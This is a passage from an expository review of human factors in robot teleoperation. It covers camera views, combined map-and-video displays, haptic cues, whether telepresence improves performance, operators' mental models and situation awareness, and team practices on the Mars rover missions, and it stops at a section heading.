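Tilting the camera down or moving it back brings the front of the robot into view and loses little more than a strip of the picture. A taller mast gives a more familiar viewpoint but prevents the robot from entering a low void.

A second camera can restore the difference between the views of two eyes. Chen and colleagues collected mixed evidence on stereoscopic displays. In one driving study, people hit fewer obstacles with stereo than with a single camera. Stereo displays also help drivers notice holes and depressions. Another study found no benefit for handling a ship's crane. In a third, only inexperienced people benefited, and only on harder tasks. Operators generally prefer stereo, but it can increase motion sickness and stress.

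On slopes, an instrument can replace the operator's missing sense of balance. Wang, Lewis and Hughes (2004) developed a display that showed the robot's tilt relative to gravity. According to the review, operators who used it were more aware of the tilt, chose flatter and more direct routes, and finished sooner. The developers warned that the benefit might be limited to confusing terrain and stressful work.

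### Placing the video inside a map

None of these additions shows the operator what lies outside the picture. A robot with a laser range-finder can measure the surrounding walls and build a map as it moves, but the operator then has to relate the map to the video. If north is at the top of the map and the robot is heading south, pushing the joystick forward moves the robot's symbol down the screen. If the camera points sideways, the same command makes the scene slide across the video instead of getting closer.

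*Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) describes an interface that combines a map and video in one three-dimensional scene. The computer draws the map as a floor with raised obstacles and places a scale model of the robot on it. The video appears on a panel in front of the model, and the panel swings to the side when the camera turns. The operator sees the scene from above and behind the robot, so she can directly compare the robot's width with that of a gap. Obstacles the robot has passed stay on the map, so she doesn't have to remember them.

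In six sets of experiments, Nielsen and colleagues compared this display with a conventional one that had separate windows for the video and the map or sensor readings:

| Task and participants | Separate windows | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a real robot along a set route (8 people) | 553 seconds, 83 collisions | 270 seconds, 6 collisions |
| Exploring a simulated room (30 people with each display) | 17 could not finish; the others averaged 272 seconds and 14.9 collisions | 9 could not finish; the others averaged 178 seconds and 5.1 collisions |
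| Finding flags in simulated side corridors with a movable camera (44 people with each display) | 250 seconds, 6.0 collisions per person | 157 seconds, 0.6 collisions per person |
| Searching a simulated cave for six minutes (18 people) | 18.1 places identified, 8.6 collisions per person | 21.1 places identified, 4.8 collisions per person |
| Searching a real building (the same 18 people) | 44.5 seconds to identify each object | 40.0 seconds to identify each object; no significant difference in total time or objects found |

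In the corridor task, people using separate windows typically stopped at each junction, turned the camera, looked, turned it back and drove on. A movable camera reduced the distance they drove but not the time they took. With the combined display, they generally kept moving while they looked and did not always straighten the camera.

Another experiment indicates that the arrangement of the display mattered as well as the information in it. In a simulated maze, people using the conventional display drove faster with the map alone than with the map and video together. The video attracted their attention without helping them steer. Adding the video to the combined display did not slow people down. In a real corridor, people did best with the map and video together, but only in the combined display.

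The display also made short delays easier to manage. With a half-second delay, people using it finished a maze in about the same time as people who had the conventional display and no delay. Unlike the predictor displays that Verplank tested, the display did not calculate the robot's future position in this experiment. Nielsen and colleagues think people using it could better anticipate how the robot would respond.

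The gains in driving are large and consistent, but the gains in searching are smaller. In the real building, people identified each object about 10% faster but did not find more objects. A map of walls helps a driver avoid them, but she still has to recognise objects from the video.

The display also depends on the map. Nielsen and colleagues' laser scanned one horizontal plane a few inches above the floor, which works indoors where the floor is flat. On the farm track, it could miss a rut below that plane or a branch above it, and the driver would see open ground on the map at either spot. The simulated robots also built their maps from perfect measurements, which real sensors do not provide.

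### A viewpoint outside the machine

The combined display both adds a map and moves the operator's viewpoint outside the robot. Vona, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Control in a Digital Twin*, tested viewpoint separately. Nineteen people flew a real drone through a course of nine virtual rings. Instead of live video, their headsets showed a computer model of the room that followed the drone's movements. Each person flew with four views: from the drone itself, from slightly above and behind it, from high above and behind it looking steeply down, and from a fixed point in the corner of the room.

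The view from slightly above and behind worked best overall. Flights took 76 seconds on average, compared with 143 seconds with the view from the drone, and participants reported less mental demand and effort. The total deviation from the ideal path was about half as large, but the four views were about equally accurate per metre flown. People flew more smoothly with the view from the drone, perhaps because they were more careful. Their ratings of their own situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would come next) did not differ significantly between the views.

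Nine participants named the view from slightly above and behind as their favourite, and none named it as the worst. Six chose the view from the drone as their favourite, but nine thought it was the worst.

An outside view of this kind requires a model of the surroundings and an accurate position for the machine. Vona and colleagues had built the model in advance, and four tracking cameras in the room located the drone to within a fraction of a millimetre. A drone over unfamiliar ground has neither, so an outside view could show its operator only what its sensors had already measured.

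### Vibration as a warning

Every remedy so far adds something for the operator to look at. Priyadarshan, Pericu and colleagues (2026), in *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, also used her sense of touch. Their wheeled robot measured the distance to the nearest obstacle on each side with a laser scanner. If the obstacle was on the left, the controller in the operator's left hand vibrated. The vibration started at 0.85 metres and reached full strength at 0.50 metres. In between, its strength as a fraction of the maximum was:

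strength = (0.85 − distance) ÷ 0.35

At 0.60 metres, for example, it was about 70%. The cue covered the robot's sides, which neither its front nor its rear camera showed.

Twenty people wearing headsets drove a robot through an indoor obstacle course three times. With only the robot's two cameras, they took about 56 seconds and had 0.75 collisions per run. With a flat map added below the video, they took about 45 seconds and had 0.20 collisions. With both the map and vibration, they took about 42 seconds and had 0.30 collisions.

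Priyadarshan and colleagues suggest that the map made people stop and check before they turned, while the vibration made them confident enough to drive faster, though somewhat less safely. But with 20 runs in each condition, these averages amount to 15, 4 and 6 collisions. The map alone and the map with vibration differ by only two collisions, while one person had six in a single run, and the paper reports no tests of statistical significance. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because the obstacles stayed in the same places and the paper does not report varying the order of conditions.

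Most participants said the vibration helped them avoid collisions without distracting them. Many relied on it more than on the video to know when they were too close. However, the flat map, like Nielsen and colleagues' map, could omit uneven ground and anything above or below the height of the scan, such as an overhanging table top.

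## Telepresence: whether feeling present improves perception and performance

A tilt display, a map or a vibrating controller replaces one missing cue. Telepresence is more ambitious, because its designers hope that an operator who feels present at the remote site will see and act almost as well as if she were there. Several kinds of equipment strengthen that feeling, but there is little evidence that the feeling itself improves performance.

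### From Minsky's jacket to Sheridan's three sources

Marvin Minsky, who founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, wanted to run much of industry by remote control. In a September 1979 memo, *Toward a Remotely-Manned Energy and Production Economy*, he argued that versatile and affordable "mechanical hands" would make nuclear work safer and improve mining and transport. He expected them to take 10 to 20 years and about a billion dollars to develop.

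Minsky's essay *Telepresence*, published in the magazine *Omni* in June 1980, described a jacket lined with sensors and small motors. When the wearer moves her arm, hand or fingers, mechanical hands elsewhere copy the movement, and she sees and feels the work through their sensors. According to ISPR's *Marvin Minsky (1927-2016) and telepresence* (2016), he coined the word in this essay. When *IEEE Spectrum* reprinted it in 2010, Minsky seemed disappointed with the telepresence robots of the day. He pointed out that they all moved on wheels, which limited where they could go.

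Sheridan (1992), in *Musings on Telepresence and Virtual Presence*, traced the feeling of presence to three sources:

- the extent of the sensory information that reaches the operator
- her control over the sensors, such as being able to turn the camera by turning her head
- her ability to change the remote environment, such as pushing a branch and seeing it move

Minsky's jacket would provide all three. The supply robot's driver has some of the first, none of the second if the camera is fixed, and very little of the third because the robot has no arm.

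"Telepresence" has since come to mean a kind of equipment, a feeling or a level of skill. The Dutch research institute TNO uses it for equipment, and *TNO Human Factors*, an overview of its research, calls one ground robot "Tele-Presence Enabled". Sheridan's original definition describes a feeling, and his stricter version adds a level of skill. Researchers often call the relevant property of the equipment "immersion". According to *Measuring and Managing Presence in Virtual Environments*, a handbook chapter, Slater and Wilbur (1997) defined immersion by how far a display shuts out the physical surroundings, how many senses it serves, how far its illusion surrounds the user, and how vivid that illusion is.

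Suppose the driver of the supply robot puts on a headset that shows stereo video. The headset is immersive no matter who wears it. She may feel that she is on the farm track but still misjudge the width of a gate because the camera is only 40 centimetres above the ground. With practice, she might steer through the gate perfectly while feeling that she is sitting in a cellar looking at a picture.

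### The argument for more presence

The case for building telepresence systems has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Richer and more natural equipment makes the operator feel more present.
2. An operator who feels more present perceives and acts better.
3. Designers should therefore aim for the strongest possible feeling of presence.

The difficulty is that richer equipment usually gives the operator more information about the remote place, which could improve her performance whatever she feels. A simple model separates the two effects:

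feeling = *a* · information + *u*

performance = *b* · information + *c* · feeling

*u* stands for everything else that affects the feeling, such as how easily a person becomes absorbed. The second premise requires *c* to be greater than zero. But even if *c* is zero, feeling and performance will rise together whenever a designer adds useful information. To measure *c*, an experimenter has to change the feeling while keeping the information the same.

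Riley (2001), in *The Utility of Measures of Attention and Situation Awareness for Quantifying Telepresence*, wrote that designers generally accepted telepresence as a goal, although researchers had made little progress in linking it to performance. In her experiment, 24 people controlled a simulated rover to locate, uncover and dispose of mines while watching for low-battery signals. Three groups of eight had minefields of different difficulty. Riley measured the average time to neutralise four mines and gave participants a questionnaire about presence.

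The difficulty of the minefield significantly affected both the time and the presence scores, so it could explain a correlation between them. If closely spaced mines slow people down and break their absorption in the scene, the slowest people will report the least presence even if feeling present has no effect on their speed. Attention and a person's general tendency to become immersed also helped explain the presence scores, and either might affect performance directly.

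### More presence from the same cameras

Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence*, came closer to changing the feeling alone. Seventeen people wearing headsets steered a four-legged robot through a foam-walled maze and took pictures of circles on the walls. They could switch between a fixed camera on the robot's head and a movable camera above its body. They steered either with a joystick or by walking on a treadmill that let them move in any direction, and aimed the movable camera either with a joystick or by turning their heads. Every participant used all four combinations, three times each:

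| Steering | Camera control | Presence (1 to 10) | Time | Wall contacts | Time touching walls | Sickness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | Joystick | 5.50 | 258 s | 6.1 | 19.5 s | 0.16 |
| Treadmill | Joystick | 6.63 | 282 s | 5.1 | 23.9 s | 0.17 |
| Joystick | Head | 7.10 | 178 s | 2.8 | 11.6 s | 0.16 |
| Treadmill | Head | 7.27 | 214 s | 5.0 | 14.2 s | 0.16 |

Across these four averages, higher presence goes with shorter times (a correlation of about −0.6). But the treadmill, which gave people no new view of the maze, did not make them faster. When they aimed the camera with a joystick, walking raised the average presence score by more than a point but did not significantly change the time or the number of wall contacts. When they aimed it with their heads, walking barely changed presence, added 36 seconds, and led to more wall contacts. The overall correlation comes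 from head control of the camera, which improved both presence and speed.

These results are evidence against a large benefit from presence alone, but the effort and practice needed to walk on the treadmill could have cancelled out a small one.

Some of the benefit of head control may come from less camera switching rather than from presence. People who aimed the camera with their heads switched between cameras about twice per run, compared with six or seven times for those who used a joystick. After each switch, operators have to work out where they are looking before continuing. When Zaman and colleagues took camera use into account, the differences between the interfaces shrank by about 32% for completion time and 58% for time touching walls. They called this analysis exploratory and said that it did not establish cause. The all-joystick interface also required people to press a button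 to change between steering the robot and aiming the camera, which may account for part of its disadvantage.

Participants captured nearly all the circles with every interface. The low sickness scores may not apply to operators in general, because Zaman and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being prone to motion sickness.

### More information, with or without presence

In June 2010, TNO and the US Army Research Laboratory used a robot called Generaal to test the value of added information at Fort Benning, Georgia (Jansen, van Breda and Elliott, 2012, *Remote Auditory Target Detection Using an Unmanned Vehicle*). An operator in a tent had to find mock explosives by their sound in two rooms of a nearby building. The targets included a hand grenade near the ceiling and a block of Semtex with a timer on a chair. The reported statistics imply that 16 people took part.

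All participants wore a head-mounted display and drove the robot with a joystick. In the simplest version, they also aimed its cameras and microphones with the joystick, and received a single picture and a single sound channel. They correctly identified 61.5% of the targets and took 113.5 seconds on average. When the sensors followed their head movements instead, they took 88.8 seconds but did not identify significantly more targets (64.6%). The version that TNO called "telepresence" added stereo video and three-dimensional sound to the head tracking. Participants using it identified 87.5% of the targets and took 65.0 seconds.

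The gain from the added information is large, but it does not support the second premise, because Jansen and colleagues reported no presence scores. A listener who hears different sounds in each ear can locate a ticking timer whether or not she feels present in the room. Jansen and colleagues attribute the last improvement to the three-dimensional sound, but they added stereo video in the same step, and it may have contributed. The rooms were silent apart from the target, which made listening easier than it would be on most reconnaissance missions.

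Similarly, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that people driving a ground vehicle performed better with an immersive display, especially in stereo. Stereo adds depth information, so this result also fits either explanation.

Fang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SPOT*, compared three views for controlling a humanoid robot. Ten people, seven of them new to the work, either watched the robot from outside, saw through its cameras in a headset with a view 110 degrees wide, or used a wider stereo view that the computer kept steady when the robot turned. Each person attempted each task 20 times with each view. The times are averages for successful attempts:

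| Task | From outside | Narrower first-person view | Wide, steady first-person view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering a dropped object | 25.7 s (79.5% succeeded) | 32.1 s (96.5%) | 19.7 s (98%) |
| Fetching an object to one side | 9.2 s (99%) | 11.2 s (100%) | 7.4 s (100%) |
| Fetching two objects from opposite sides | 13.6 s (93.5%) | 15.5 s (99%) | 9.8 s (99.5%) |
| Walking to a light switch and pressing it | 16.9 s (8%) | 18.2 s (100%) | 11.5 s (100%) |

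The outside view was the least immersive, but in every task, successful attempts were faster with it than with the narrower first-person view. Operators could see a dropped object immediately instead of having to search for it. However, they judged depth badly from outside and usually missed the light switch. Drone pilots studied by Vona and colleagues also flew faster with a view from behind the drone than with one from on board.

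Fang and colleagues then removed one feature at a time from the wide view. Without stabilisation, the light switch task took 18.4 seconds instead of 11.5, but fetching two objects took only 0.8 seconds longer. Stabilisation therefore helped mainly when the robot had to turn. With a narrower picture, fetching two objects took 14.1 seconds instead of 9.8, because one object was often out of sight. Losing stereo slowed both tasks because operators needed several tries to judge the distance between gripper and target. These differences follow from what each task required operators to see, and a general feeling of presence would not easily explain them.

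Immersion can also be uncomfortable. People rated their comfort at 4.8 out of 5 with the outside view, 4.0 with the wide and steady view, and 1.4 with the narrower first-person view.

### Where hand-eye skill carries over

Defenders of telepresence can reply that it is valuable mainly because it lets operators use skills they already have. People have spent their lives coordinating their eyes, heads and hands, and they can apply that skill to remote work if the equipment preserves the coordination. The history of remote handling supports this, since operators worked far faster with master-slave arms like Goertz's than with a joystick.

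Dincer, Zaremski and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation*, offer more recent evidence. Their 31 participants took hold of one robot arm and moved it, and an identical arm copied the movement at a table. They put cups inside other cups, stacked T-shaped blocks and lowered a loop over a stand. They did each task four times with each of four views in a headset:

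- four flat video windows
- stereo video from above the copying arm
- a three-dimensional model of the objects, made of about 75,000 coloured points
- the same model with a close-up video from the robot's wrist

Participants were most successful and fastest with the model with the close-up, and least successful and slowest with the flat windows. They generally rated the two model views as more efficient and satisfying than the stereo video, even though the video looked more like normal sight than a cloud of fuzzy points did.

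Dincer and colleagues concluded that "immersion alone is not sufficient", and they explained the result by whether what participants saw matched what their hands felt. The headset drew the model over the arm that the participant was holding, so she saw the objects where her hand felt them to be. With stereo video, she never saw the arm she was holding, and the picture did not match what she felt. Some people also reported dizziness. However, the model also provided explicit depth, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from matching hand and eye. The experiment also did not compare presence scores for the four views.

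Skill transfers only when the machine responds enough like the operator's own body. In Zaman and colleagues' maze, turning the head to look worked well but walking did not, although people practise both all their lives. A treadmill turned each person's steps into a speed command for a robot that could not exceed half a metre per second. The robot did not move forward by the length of each step, so much of what people knew about walking did not apply.

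### Bomb-disposal operators and their robots

Bomb-disposal robots pose a problem for the view that presence comes from immersive equipment. Operators using conventional single-camera video can locate an object by touching it with the robot's arm, but according to *Study of high-definition and stereoscopic head-aimed vision for improved teleoperation*, this may set off the explosive.

Some operators feel closely connected to their robots. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. They all described a robot as a tool or machine, but many also described it as part of themselves. A 22-year-old Army sergeant called it "just an extension of my hands". A Marine said that a robot takes on its operator's personality and that people could tell who was driving by how it worked.

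Held's (1992) theory of presence may explain this. He argued that people feel present in a place when they can anticipate the results of their actions there and their senses confirm what they expected. A practised operator can anticipate those results even with a poor picture. One of Carpenter's interviewees said that each robot had its own quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and that losing a familiar one meant learning "a whole new robot". On Held's account, skill can produce the feeling of presence. This is another reason the best operators might report the most presence even if it did not improve their performance.

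The interviews do not show whether these operators felt present at the bomb. A tennis player may feel that her racket is part of her arm without feeling that she is somewhere else. Carpenter did not measure presence or compare operators' performance, and she warned against generalising from a small sample.

The operators also described what they could not perceive or do. One said that when the radio link failed for two or three seconds, she no longer knew which way the robot was facing and had to stop, turn the cameras and work out its position again. Another, a Navy team leader, described his ideal robot as "a full human avatar", which would let him do everything at the bomb that he could do in person.

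## The operator's mental picture of the distant place

An operator steers partly by the screen and partly by what she remembers and expects. The bomb-disposal operator who lost her bearings during a brief radio failure had to rebuild that knowledge. Researchers have several names for this knowledge, but the names refer to different things, and an operator can be right about one and wrong about another.

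### Four kinds of knowledge

A mental model is a person's internal account of how a system or place is arranged and behaves, which she uses to explain and predict its behavior. In this section, the term means the operator's account of the machine. The supervisor of the supply robot has such a model if she knows that the robot draws more current uphill and stops when its wheels slip.

An operator's spatial map is her knowledge of where things are at the site, such as the gate, the ford and the barn. Situation awareness is her understanding of what is happening there now and what is likely to happen soon. The operative image, a term from the Soviet psychologist Dmitri Ochanine, is the picture of an object that a person forms for a particular task. It omits features that are irrelevant to the task and exaggerates the relevant ones.

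| The supervisor is right about | But | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine: it stops when its wheels slip | Her map puts the ford 300 metres too far on | The robot stops in the ford. She blames mud, orders it to try again and drives it in deeper |
| The map: she knows every bend, and that a branch lies across one of them | Her model is wrong: she thinks the robot steers around obstacles, when it only brakes | She waits for it to go round the branch |
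| The machine and the map | She has not noticed that the battery is draining at twice the usual rate | The robot runs out of charge before the wood |
| The machine, the map and the robot's present state | Her operative image suits driving the route forwards and leaves out the places wide enough to turn | When the soldiers move and she has to recall the robot, she cannot say where it could turn round |

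Pilots' experience shows that such a split can happen. Nosulenko, Barabanshikov and colleagues, in *Man–technology interaction* (2005), describe Soviet and Russian research that divided a pilot's picture of a flight into the aircraft's position in space, the instrument readings and the physical feel of the aircraft. A pilot who urgently has to level the aircraft can line up the needles automatically, without any conscious picture of her altitude, and may do so too close to the ground. In the opposite failure, which pilots call "scattered arrows", the dials stop making sense even though the pilot has no false sensation of the aircraft's position. A remote operator has even less information to rely on, because she does not feel the machine move.

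### Ochanine's operative image

Ochanine ran a laboratory for the psychology of work in Moscow from 1960 and moved to France in 1975, according to Weill-Fassina (2016), in *L'image opérative de Dimitri Ochanine en contexte*. Teiger (2013), in *Presentación esquemática del concepto de representación en ergonomía*, reports that he liked to say the idea of the operative image came to him in a snow-covered Moscow square, where the paths people had trodden bore no relation to the geometrical ones the architect had designed. Teiger also describes the research that followed, which included laboratory experiments on remote driving and studies of power station control rooms.

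In the power stations, Ochanine found that operators used only some of the available information, and that the engineers' complete diagram of the plant hindered them more than it helped. He redrew the diagram of an oil circuit to separate the indicators from the valves and pumps, set the main pumps in a row that operators could see at once, and give the generator a distinctive shape. Such diagrams were partly incorrect as engineering, but he reported to a congress in Moscow in 1966 that people who used them in his experiments performed significantly better than people who used conventional ones. Neither Teiger nor Weill-Fassina gives the size of the difference.

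Ochanine contrasted the operative image with a "cognitive image". A cognitive image reflects all of an object's accessible properties and is better the more complete it is, while an operative image is better the less it hinders the operator. He called the operative image's exaggerations "functional deformation". Teiger stresses that this deformation is not error, because it ranks the parts of an object by their importance to the operator. For the driver of the supply robot, two kilometres of track might shrink to a gate, a ford and four bad bends, with almost nothing between them.

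The image also depends on the goal. In a 1973 experiment, Ochanine asked some people to stop a cyclical process before a fault occurred and others to stop it as soon as one did. The two groups watched different indicators, and the group told to act before the fault did better. Similarly, a supervisor told to keep the robot from getting stuck would watch the motor current and the weather, while one told to report when it was stuck could watch just its speed.

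A selective picture has a drawback. Nosulenko and colleagues warn that when one signal dominates a pilot's instrument image, she performs one part of the action quickly and accurately, but the action as a whole becomes less reliable. On the farm track, the danger is a branch on a stretch that the driver's picture leaves out. Teiger adds that an operative image stays fresh through use, so rare incidents are a particular problem.

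### Joining views, filling gaps and updating

The operator of a moving camera has to build a mental map from views she sees one at a time. She joins them by recognising the same object in two views, or by tracking how far the robot has moved and turned. Errors accumulate with the second method. If she misjudges one turn by 10 degrees and the robot then travels 100 metres in a straight line, it ends up about 17 metres to one side of where she thinks it is (100 × sin 10°). Recognising a landmark corrects the mistake, but if every bend looks alike, she may match what she sees to the wrong bend and become more confident in a false map.

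The operator fills the gaps between views with assumptions. If a track disappears behind a barn and reappears on the other side, she will probably assume that it runs straight behind it. She will usually be right, and she could not plan a route without such guesses. The difficulty is that she may later forget which parts of her mental map she saw and which she assumed.

Her memory of the parts she did see also goes out of date. Suppose the track has 20 sections and each has a 2% chance per day of changing in a way that matters to the robot. After a week, any one section has an 87% chance of being as she remembers it. But if the changes are independent, the chance that all 20 are unchanged is only 6% (0.98 to the power of 140). She can reasonably trust her memory of any one section, but she should still expect to be wrong about some part of the track.

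### Turning the camera's directions into one's own

An operator of a remote arm has a further task, because the camera rarely faces the same way as she does. Suppose the camera's position turns the arm's movements on the screen by an angle *θ* from the movements of her hand. If she moves her hand a distance *m* and makes no allowance for the angle, the arm on the screen ends up away from where she wanted it by:

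error = 2 · *m* · sin(*θ* ÷ 2)

When the operator's view is rotated 20 degrees relative to her controls, the error is about a third of the intended movement. At 60 degrees it equals the whole movement, so a 10-centimetre push leaves the arm 10 centimetres from its target. At 180 degrees the arm moves in the opposite direction. To avoid these errors, she has to rotate each intended movement in her head before making it. Psychologists have found that rotating an object mentally takes longer as the angle increases.

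Argonne National Laboratory encountered this problem while dismantling the inside of a retired nuclear reactor. The operators controlled two arms, each with six independent motions, while watching an arc of monitors connected to several movable cameras. DeJong, Colgate and Peshkin report in *Improving Teleoperation* (2004) that only 60% of the people Argonne tested were skilled enough to complete tasks. Operators spent over 90% of their time setting up for tasks rather than performing them, and found switching between camera views especially tiring. The paper does not state how many people Argonne tested or how much of the setup was mental work, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the difficulty came from rotation.

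One experiment isolated the effect of screen placement on operators' speed. Twelve people used a hand controller to move a pointer on a robot arm from one hanging pipe to another, while two cameras watched the arm from the left and the right. The experimenters changed only the placement of the two screens. A move took 27.5 seconds on average when each screen stood at an angle that matched its camera, and 29.9 seconds when both screens were side by side in a flat plane. When the experimenters swapped the angled screens, which introduced a large rotation between each camera's angle and its screen's, the average rose to 43.0 seconds.

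The quickest moves took nine or ten seconds in every arrangement, but the slowest took 310 seconds with the swapped screens and under 100 with the others. Rotation therefore seems to have mainly made occasional moves much slower, rather than slowing every move equally. Participants also found the swapped arrangement harder to learn, harder to use once learned, and more tiring.

By contrast, a shift in position alone causes operators little difficulty. People use a mouse on a desk to move a pointer on an upright screen without thinking about it. DeJong and colleagues concluded that designers should remove rotations first, if necessary by having the computer turn the controller's axes whenever the camera turns. The computer has to wait until the operator stops pushing the controller before it turns the axes, or the arm will swerve.

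An operator who moves to one side of an ordinary screen sees a flat picture at an angle, but with a stereo screen the scene itself seems to turn with her, so a hand that pointed at her still points at her. For this reason, surgical consoles such as the da Vinci hold the surgeon's head in one place.

### Situation awareness and how to measure it

In 1995, Mica Endsley set out the most widely used account of situation awareness, which has three levels. At the first level, a person perceives the relevant elements around her. At the second, she understands what they mean together, and at the third, she projects what will happen next.

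Suppose the supply robot has 600 metres to go, has 30% of its charge left, and is using 6% per 100 metres. A supervisor who has read all three numbers has reached the first level. If she realises that consumption is unusually high because the track is wet, she has reached the second level. At the third level, she works out that the robot needs 36% to arrive and will stop about 100 metres short.

Endsley also developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to measure this knowledge. The experimenter runs a simulation, freezes it at a moment the operator cannot predict, and blanks the displays. The operator then answers questions such as where the robot is, which way it is facing and whether it can reach its destination. The experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record.

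Unlike the ratings that Vona and colleagues collected from drone pilots, the method does not rely on the operator's opinion of herself. An operator who has missed something is unaware of it, so her rating cannot reflect it.

Freezing has weaknesses of its own. The questions can teach operators what to watch for in the rest of the session. Blanking the screen makes the test partly one of memory, and an operator who knows exactly where to look up the battery charge may not bother to remember it. The method also needs a simulation, since researchers can't pause a real vehicle on a slope or a real surgical operation.

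### A label or a cause?

Critics doubt that situation awareness explains anything. In a 1995 paper, *Situation awareness: proceed with caution*, the psychologist John Flach warned of a circular argument. For example, an investigator might say that a remote driver hit a gatepost because she had lost situation awareness, when his only evidence that she had lost it is that she hit the gatepost.

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued more broadly that researchers who study people at work are prone to "folk models", which have three faults. Such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specific, measurable parts, they cannot be falsified, and people easily extend them to situations they were never meant for. Their main example was complacency about automation, but the same objections apply to any account that treats "loss of awareness"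 as a complete explanation. The dispute has practical consequences because investigators and courts have used the phrase against individual operators.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust rest on a large body of experiments, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, with support from computational models. They also insisted that all three are distinct from performance. They described situation awareness as a continuous diagnosis of the state of a changing world, which can be right even if the action that follows is wrong.

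The freeze method supports the reply because it avoids Flach's circle by measuring awareness separately from performance. An operator can answer the questions badly in a run without accidents, or answer them all correctly and then hit the gatepost because her hand slipped. The method also lets designers test specific predictions. A designer who thinks drivers lose track of which way the robot is facing can add a compass arrow, freeze the simulation after a turn and ask them. If their answers do not improve, she was wrong to expect the arrow to help.

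But this defence works only if somebody asks the operator the questions before the outcome is known. After a real accident there are usually no answers to compare with the facts, so the investigator must again infer what the operator knew from the crash. Even a good measurement shows only what the operator did not know, not why. A driver who did not know where the gatepost was may have had a narrow camera, a wrong map or an urgent message to answer, and each needs a different remedy. Situation awareness is therefore much more useful as a finding to be explained than as an explanation of the accident.

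### Maps that grow while the robot explores

When operators find it hard to join separate views, a computer can do some of it for them. *Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* (Page, Susbielle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a drone's pictures into a lifelike three-dimensional map during the flight. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs instead of solid surfaces. The operator sees a model of the drone inside the map and can look at it from any side without moving the real drone. She steers by moving a second model to where the drone should go.

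Such a map helps only if it keeps up with the camera. The drone turned 90 degrees in about four seconds, and the system produced a usable map of the newly visible area in about five. An earlier system that also used Gaussian splatting needed 35 seconds, and on the same laptop it refreshed the operator's view only once per second, which was too slow for flying.

Five people who had never flown a drone tested the system. After a minute of exploring an unfamiliar arena, each had to drop a marker on one of three identical white targets and then fly back to the start. The experimenters identified the correct target only by its surroundings, such as "the target next to the red chair". With plain video, everyone could complete the task, but the markers landed inaccurately. An older mapping system improved the accuracy, but its picture was so poor that two of the five could not correctly identify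 the target. The new map gave the fastest times and the most accurate drops.

The task is a clever test of a spatial map because the operator has to connect an object she has seen with a place she can return to. However, Page and colleagues did not question the operators separately. They inferred better situation awareness from better performance, an inference Flach warned against. The participants also apparently used plain video first and the new system last, so practice may explain some of the gain.

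The system assumes that nothing moves once it has mapped an area. A lifelike picture of an old scene could mislead an operator more than a crude one, because she could not tell by looking at it that it was out of date. A designer could reduce the risk by fading the parts the camera has not recorded recently, or by marking them with a date.

### When operator and robot judge the ground differently

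Even with a perfect map, the driver could not tell whether the robot could cross a patch of ground. Her judgment also depends on her mental model of the robot, and a robot with its own sensors may assess the ground differently. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of research on ground robots, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers have mostly asked only whether the robot can cross. They propose asking whether the robot and the operator agree that it can.

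Two operators with the same robot and the same image on screen may make different decisions. An operator may refuse to cross ground that the robot rates as passable because it looks uncertain to her, or override a warning because she has crossed similar ground before. According to the survey, experienced operators tend to be better at predicting how a robot will behave on a given surface, while novices rely on explicit feedback and drive more cautiously.

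Feng and colleagues suggest several preliminary measures of this agreement. One compares the points at which the human and the robot change their minds:

alignment = 1 − |human threshold − robot threshold| ÷ range

The alignment value cannot fall below zero. Suppose the supply robot accepts slopes of up to 25 degrees, its driver refuses anything above 15, and the range under consideration is 20 degrees. The alignment is then 1 − 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If the value were low, a designer could expect conflicts over control on slopes between 15 and 25 degrees. A high value would not mean the ground was safe, because the driver and the robot could both accept a slope on which the robot would roll over.

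### A picture that a team holds together

Operators often build their picture with other people's help. *Moonlight in Miami* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) analysed what five robot operators and their teammates said to one another during a 16-hour rescue drill. The operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than steering it. They had trouble fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site, and made up for it by talking to teammates there to relate what was on the screen to what they already knew and to work out where to search next.

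Five operators in one drill are too few to give percentages that apply generally, and their talk reveals only the thoughts they put into words. But the finding agrees with Argonne's experience that operators can spend most of their time preparing to act. It also means that testing one person alone with a screen may underestimate what that person could do in a team.

The teams that ran the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had to build their picture of the rovers' surroundings almost entirely from data, because nobody had ever been there. William Clancey, a computer scientist, observed the mission's scientists from its first months in 2004. In *Working on Mars* (2012), he described them as imagining themselves in the rover's place and talking as though they were moving across the planet. He objected to calling the rovers robotic geologists, because the people on Earth were doing the geology.

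For *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015), the sociologist Janet Vertesi spent about two years with the team and found that members used their own bodies to work out what the rover could see and reach. They bent an arm to mimic the robot's arm, turned their heads and trunks to mimic its cameras, or leaned to show how it would sit on a slope. Like DeJong and colleagues' angled screens, taking up the rover's position spared them from rotating its directions in their heads. The gestures also let team members see and correct each other's idea of where the rover was.

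Vertesi also described how the scientists processed the rovers' pictures. A geologist might exaggerate the colours until two similar soils looked different, while the people who planned the drives marked the same ground for slopes and hazards. She called this "drawing as", because each version presented the scene as something in particular. These pictures resemble Ochanine's operative images, but they were on a screen, where people with other tasks could compare and dispute them. The team then had to agree on a single plan for the rover.

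Neither book compares these practices with another way of running a rover, so neither can show how much the gestures or the altered pictures improved decisions. The practices also took time, which the Mars teams had because they usually sent commands once a day. If the supply robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and the next bend is 100 metres ahead, its supervisor has 50 seconds to consult anyone before the robot reaches it.

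## Supervisory control: knowing a system through its data

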